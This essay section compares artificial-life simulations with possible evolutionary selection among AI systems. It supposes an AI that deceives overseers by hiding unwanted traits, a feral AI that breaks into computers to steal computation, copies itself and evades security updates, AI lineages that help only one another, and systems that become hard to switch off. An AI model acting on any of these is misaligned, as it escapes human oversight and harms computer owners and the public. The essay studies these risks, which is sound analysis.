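| Candidate | Who or what copies it | Closest simulated case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developers, and anyone who downloads an open model | Avida's organisms, which gain from tasks that people reward | Copies are usually exact, and developers alter them by retraining |
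| Prompts and memories | Users and agents | Inherited personalities in TerraLingua | Text can pass between unrelated systems |
| Whole agents | Users, or agents with access to computers | Tierra's programs | An agent may combine several models and exist only briefly |
| Companies | Founders and imitators | Waves of replicators and parasites that spread or collapse together | Companies rarely have offspring that closely resemble them |

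Selection among AI systems may favour different traits from selection among the companies that use them. In Takeuchi and Hogeweg's model, selection within a wave favoured harmful parasites, while selection between waves favoured milder ones. Similarly, a manipulative AI system might displace others inside a company and then ruin the company through lawsuits. Whether manipulation spreads would depend on how quickly companies fail compared with how quickly systems replace one another within them.

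The candidates also exchange parts. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection is somewhat weaker when companies borrow one another's improvements, because lines of descent become tangled. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares such borrowing to bacteria acquiring genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages. Borrowing can reduce the advantage of any one lineage, but it can also let a useful trait spread much faster than the lineage where it arose. The best candidate for the replicator may then be a technique or a piece of code.

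### Foresight and redesign

Most of the simulations produced variation through random, usually small errors, whereas engineers can change an AI system deliberately and replace large parts of it at once. *Digital Red Queen* comes closest to this, because it used a language model to write and revise programs for Core War. However, its software selected those programs by a fixed rule. AI developers can change their selection criteria when they dislike the results, and can try to remove a trait that took many generations to accumulate.

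Agents that foresee consequences might also avoid some of the traps in the simulations. A fast-breeding predator strips its surroundings of prey because it cannot predict the shortage. An AI agent could predict it and hold back, but it might also predict that a rival will take whatever it leaves, in which case foresight gives it no reason to hold back. In Gupta and colleagues' fishing societies, a shared rule helped more than learning from successful peers did. Foresight is therefore most likely to produce restraint where agents can make and enforce agreements.

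It can equally serve expansion. According to Open Forum, Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could work out which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, and then find the code for them without waiting for the right mutation.

Boudry and Friederich think that very intelligent AIs would direct their own evolution and would have no reason to submit to blind selection. Their argument is most convincing for a single AI without rivals. If many AIs design their own successors, selection still acts on them, as it does on Hanson's interstellar colonists. The AIs whose successors spread furthest will become more common, even if every design is deliberate.

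A trait such as deception could also interfere with human selection. An AI that understood how people were choosing among systems could hide the traits they wanted to remove, which a dog cannot do. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is circular, because an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had them. This objection is weaker than it seems, because selection never creates the first example of a trait, and training or a malicious user could supply one. Their stronger objection is that a Darwinian account also requires selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers responding effectively.

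### Who pays for computation, and what theft costs

People pay for an AI system's computation as long as its work seems worth the price. This kind of selection is most like Avida with depletable resources, where the reward for a task falls as more organisms perform it. The price of an AI service may also fall as more systems offer it, which would leave room for specialists. If demand were so great that new suppliers barely affected the price, the outcome might be closer to Avida with abundant resources, where the fastest-growing type dominated.

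As in Tierra, whether size is an advantage depends on how rewards are allocated, since a large AI model has to earn enough extra to cover its higher costs. The comparison with Tierra and Avida fails where an AI can influence the people who pay for it, because Avida's organisms could not persuade the experimenters to raise a reward or make the experimenters depend on a calculation.

An agent that broke into other people's computers would avoid paying for computing. The nearest simulated case is energy theft in the Z80 soups, where a thief used up energy that it and its partner needed. An AI on a stolen server might face no such shortage, because the owner would keep paying for electricity until someone noticed. The main drawback of theft would then be the risk of discovery. If owners removed each copy after ten days on average, the lineage would grow only if each copy established, on average,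 more than one other before its removal.

That condition is harder to meet if people learn from each discovery. In the soups, a victim could stop a thief by overwriting its code, but it could not warn other programs. A security company that finds one copy of a feral AI can update the defences of millions of machines. The AI might then alter its next copies to evade those defences, so a fixed rate of discovery probably describes only the early stages.

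### Whether copies stay close together

Restraint evolved in the predator models because a lineage that consumed too much exhausted its own surroundings. The internet is more like a well-mixed population, since software can often reach a distant server as easily as a nearby one. An AI lineage that used up one source of computation could therefore move to another before its descendants ran short.

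Separate company networks and isolated computers would restore some distance between AI systems. These barriers might favour restraint if a lineage had to live on one network's resources for a long time. If the lineage could regularly escape, the barriers might instead favour skill at crossing them, much as Ray's apocalypse eliminated organisms that never moved.

In well-mixed Stringmol populations, parasites repeatedly destroyed the replicators they needed. This weakens Boudry's argument that feral AIs would not destroy human society because parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. The simulations do not predict human extinction, since people, unlike those replicators, can recognise and fight a threat. But they do suggest that natural parasites, many of which spread locally, are an unreliable guide to software that can spread anywhere.

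AI copies might not need to be neighbours to help one another. They could perhaps recognise relatives by checking one another's code, as the simulation did for Avida's organisms. They could then share resources across a network while excluding outsiders. Such cooperation would not necessarily benefit people. Hendrycks often counts AIs that are altruistic only towards other AIs as selfish, because they help spread information similar to their own.

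### Whether unused resources remain

New uses for AI may resemble the empty space ahead of a spreading population, since the first system to enter a market can attract customers before it has rivals. Developers that release systems quickly would then have an advantage over those that spend longer testing them. Müller and colleagues similarly warn that markets can reward speed over safety.

The match is worse for computing hardware. Nearly every computer, even an idle one, has an owner, so an AI that spreads to it must pay, get permission or break in. This is more like Burton and colleagues' simulations with a second species already in the territory, where competitive ability mattered more than it did in empty space. But the territory in those simulations was fixed, whereas people keep building data centres, so the supply of computation can grow as long as AI systems earn enough to pay for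 it.

If that growth stopped, early expansionists might still keep their share. In Perkins and colleagues' model, fast dispersers kept their gains unless they were worse at competing when crowded. An AI system that spread early might keep its position because companies had built their operations around it, even if a later system worked better. Hendrycks's example of the system that is hard to switch off would then apply to a whole market. But customers could still change their minds, and public authorities could require systems to be easy to replace, and the model has no equivalent of either.

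### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

The arguments so far treat AI systems and people as separate populations. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers whether they could instead become parts of one evolutionary individual, a unit that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole. The cells of an animal became such a unit when selection began to act on whole bodies. Rainey's paper, in *Comptes Rendus Biologies*, develops an idea from Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*

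Rainey does not think that current AI models reproduce in the Darwinian sense. They keep useful changes when developers retrain them, but they persist as infrastructure and leave no offspring. Rainey says that they can influence which people succeed, but that the combination of human and AI does not itself reproduce. Hendrycks counts this retraining process as inheritance, because each version resembles the last.

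This could change in two ways. AI systems could form their own reproducing lineages and enter a partnership with people, as separate organisms do in a symbiosis. Or children could inherit AI systems derived from their parents' systems, so that each family passed on a human and an AI component together. The second route would probably be slow, because human generations last decades. For selection to act on the pair, a family would also have to preserve recognisable traits in its AI through many changes of technology.

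Companies could reproduce much faster. They already vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily have offspring. Rainey suggests that a company might store its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system. Someone could then copy the system to a new location, where it would recruit staff and create a company much like the first. Competition would favour the companies that produced the most descendants, and these companies might hire or keep employees according to how well they followed the AI's routines.

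In this case the whole would expand while its human parts lost independence. Rainey compares what might happen to them with what happened to mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in animal and plant cells. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Creating AI would not guarantee people the controlling position. The closest simulated case is Boerlijst and Hogeweg's spiral waves, where selection among spirals could favour traits that harmed the individuals within them.

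Rainey presents this as speculation, and no company yet reproduces in the way described. Open Forum doubts that current trends amount to a major evolutionary transition, since ordinary evolution also produces greater complexity and new forms of organisation. Still, under this argument, people could remain involved in every decision to copy an AI system while competition among companies increasingly determined what they decided, a possibility that the contrast between domesticated and feral AI can miss.
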